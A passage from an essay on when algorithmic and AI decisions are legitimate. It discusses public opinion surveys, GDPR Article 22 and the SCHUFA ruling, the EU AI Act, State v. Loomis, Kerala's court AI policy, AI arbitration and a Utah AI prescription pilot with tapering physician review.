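Whether the public accepts the use of an algorithm is a separate question from whether its use is legitimate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that 56 per cent of Americans in a 2018 Pew survey found risk scores for parole unacceptable, but a parole board did not lose its legal authority by using one. If 90 per cent of the public were willing to let an algorithm jail defendants, their approval would not amount to authorisation by a legislature. It would not amount to the defendant's consent either, and most of those who approved would never expect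 the algorithm to decide their own case.

Public opinion about who should decide also changes more easily than the authority to decide should. People in Bambauer and Risch's survey tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the software first assigned them. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that people became less willing to accept AI decisions between two surveys. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* describes an experiment in which people preferred an algorithm to make a decision about fairness but were happier with the decisions that humans made. It is hard to say whether a government should follow people's preference for the algorithm or their greater satisfaction with human decisions.

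Surveys still matter to lawmakers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point to evidence that people comply more readily with authorities whose procedures seem fair, and Bambauer and Risch argue that regulators should give people's preferences more weight. Giving preferences more weight is reasonable for loans and gift cards, where an unhappy customer could often choose another firm. For decisions that bind people whether they agree or not, a legislature can use surveys to learn what voters want, but it still has to pass the law.

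### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies regardless of how accurate the program is or whether the decision involves contested values. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

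The rule depends on the difference between a prediction and a decision, which the EU's Court of Justice examined in December 2023. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, had given a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had made no decision, and the bank that made the decision could not explain the score.

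The ruling limits how far an organisation can rely on separating predictions from values. If a bank's staff refuse nearly everyone below a certain score, the forecast in practice determines the decision, even though the bank may say that its staff set the policy and the score is only a forecast. The third procedure in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's survey, in which an official usually relies on the algorithm alone, might therefore count as automated, although the public thought it about as fair as a human decision.

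The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI that helps judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, not trusting them too much, and overruling them. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, adds that humans must make the final decisions in court. Under the Act as adopted, the duties for these systems apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

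Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited using AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The prohibition resembles the philosophical objection to detaining people because they are like others who offended, and it applies however accurate the profile is.

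### Risk scores and AI in the courtroom

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen his high score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not check the score because the company kept its method secret, and that the score described groups of offenders rather than him. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge must give independent reasons for the sentence, and the report containing the score must warn about the score's limitations.

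Of these rules, this one comes closest to separating a prediction from a value judgment. A judge may use the score as information about risk, for example when considering whether the community can safely supervise an offender, but must justify the severity of the punishment on other grounds. This is hard to enforce because a judge who has seen a high score can give a longer sentence and cite the seriousness of the crime, perhaps without knowing how much the score influenced her. Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to scores that they were free to ignore.

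In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, adopted a simpler policy for its district courts. Judges may not use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, but approved tools may help with tasks such as translation if people check the results. The ban covers simple factual findings as well as difficult questions of fairness, so it keeps judges responsible for the whole decision. It is easier to enforce than the Wisconsin rule, but it prevents any improvement AI could make to the factual findings.

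### Arbitration by consent

Arbitrators get their authority from the parties, who agree to let a private person settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI analyses the claims and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final award.

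Such disputes can involve value judgments, such as whether a builder took reasonable care. The association lets AI help with them anyway, because two companies can agree to settle their own dispute in a way that a court could not impose on them. Consent is a weaker justification if one side had little choice, as when a small subcontractor must accept a large developer's standard terms. Consent also covers only the parties, and not, for example, a neighbour whose wall the builder damaged.

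### Prescriptions under decreasing review

In a Utah pilot, doctors review an AI's prescriptions less closely as it treats more patients. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI has been allowed to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

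These case numbers give patients some protection, but less than they may seem to. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. After 500 cases without a serious error, it could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or six patients in 1,000. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for a drug that can stop someone's heart. The schedule also protects patients only if officials act on what the reviews find, and don't relax oversight merely because 500 people have been treated.

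The same method would work less well for value-laden decisions. A physician can check whether a cream suited a patient's skin, and the patient can report whether it helped. If an AI decided which prisoners had been punished enough, reviewers could record only how often they agreed with it.

The rules therefore respond to different things, and better performance would loosen only some of them.

| Rule | What it mainly tracks | Would a better record loosen it? |
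|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Effect on the person, with exceptions for contract, law and consent | No |
| EU AI Act, on courts | Effect on rights, and the judge's role | No |
| *State v. Loomis* | Defendants' rights, and what the judge uses the score for | It might remove some warnings |
| Kerala's court policy | The judge's responsibility | No |
| AI arbitration | Consent, in a limited type of dispute | Only if it persuaded more parties to agree |
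| Utah's acne pilot | Low stakes and experience under review | Yes, if officials act on the reviews |

None of the six rules depends on whether a decision involves a value judgment, although the Wisconsin court's came close. As a result, Article 22 can give someone a right to human intervention over a credit score, which is mostly a prediction that lenders can check against repayment records. Choosing which news stories millions of people see requires a judgment about what deserves their attention, but a program that does this would probably fall outside all six rules, because no single choice has a legal or similarly serious effect on any one reader.
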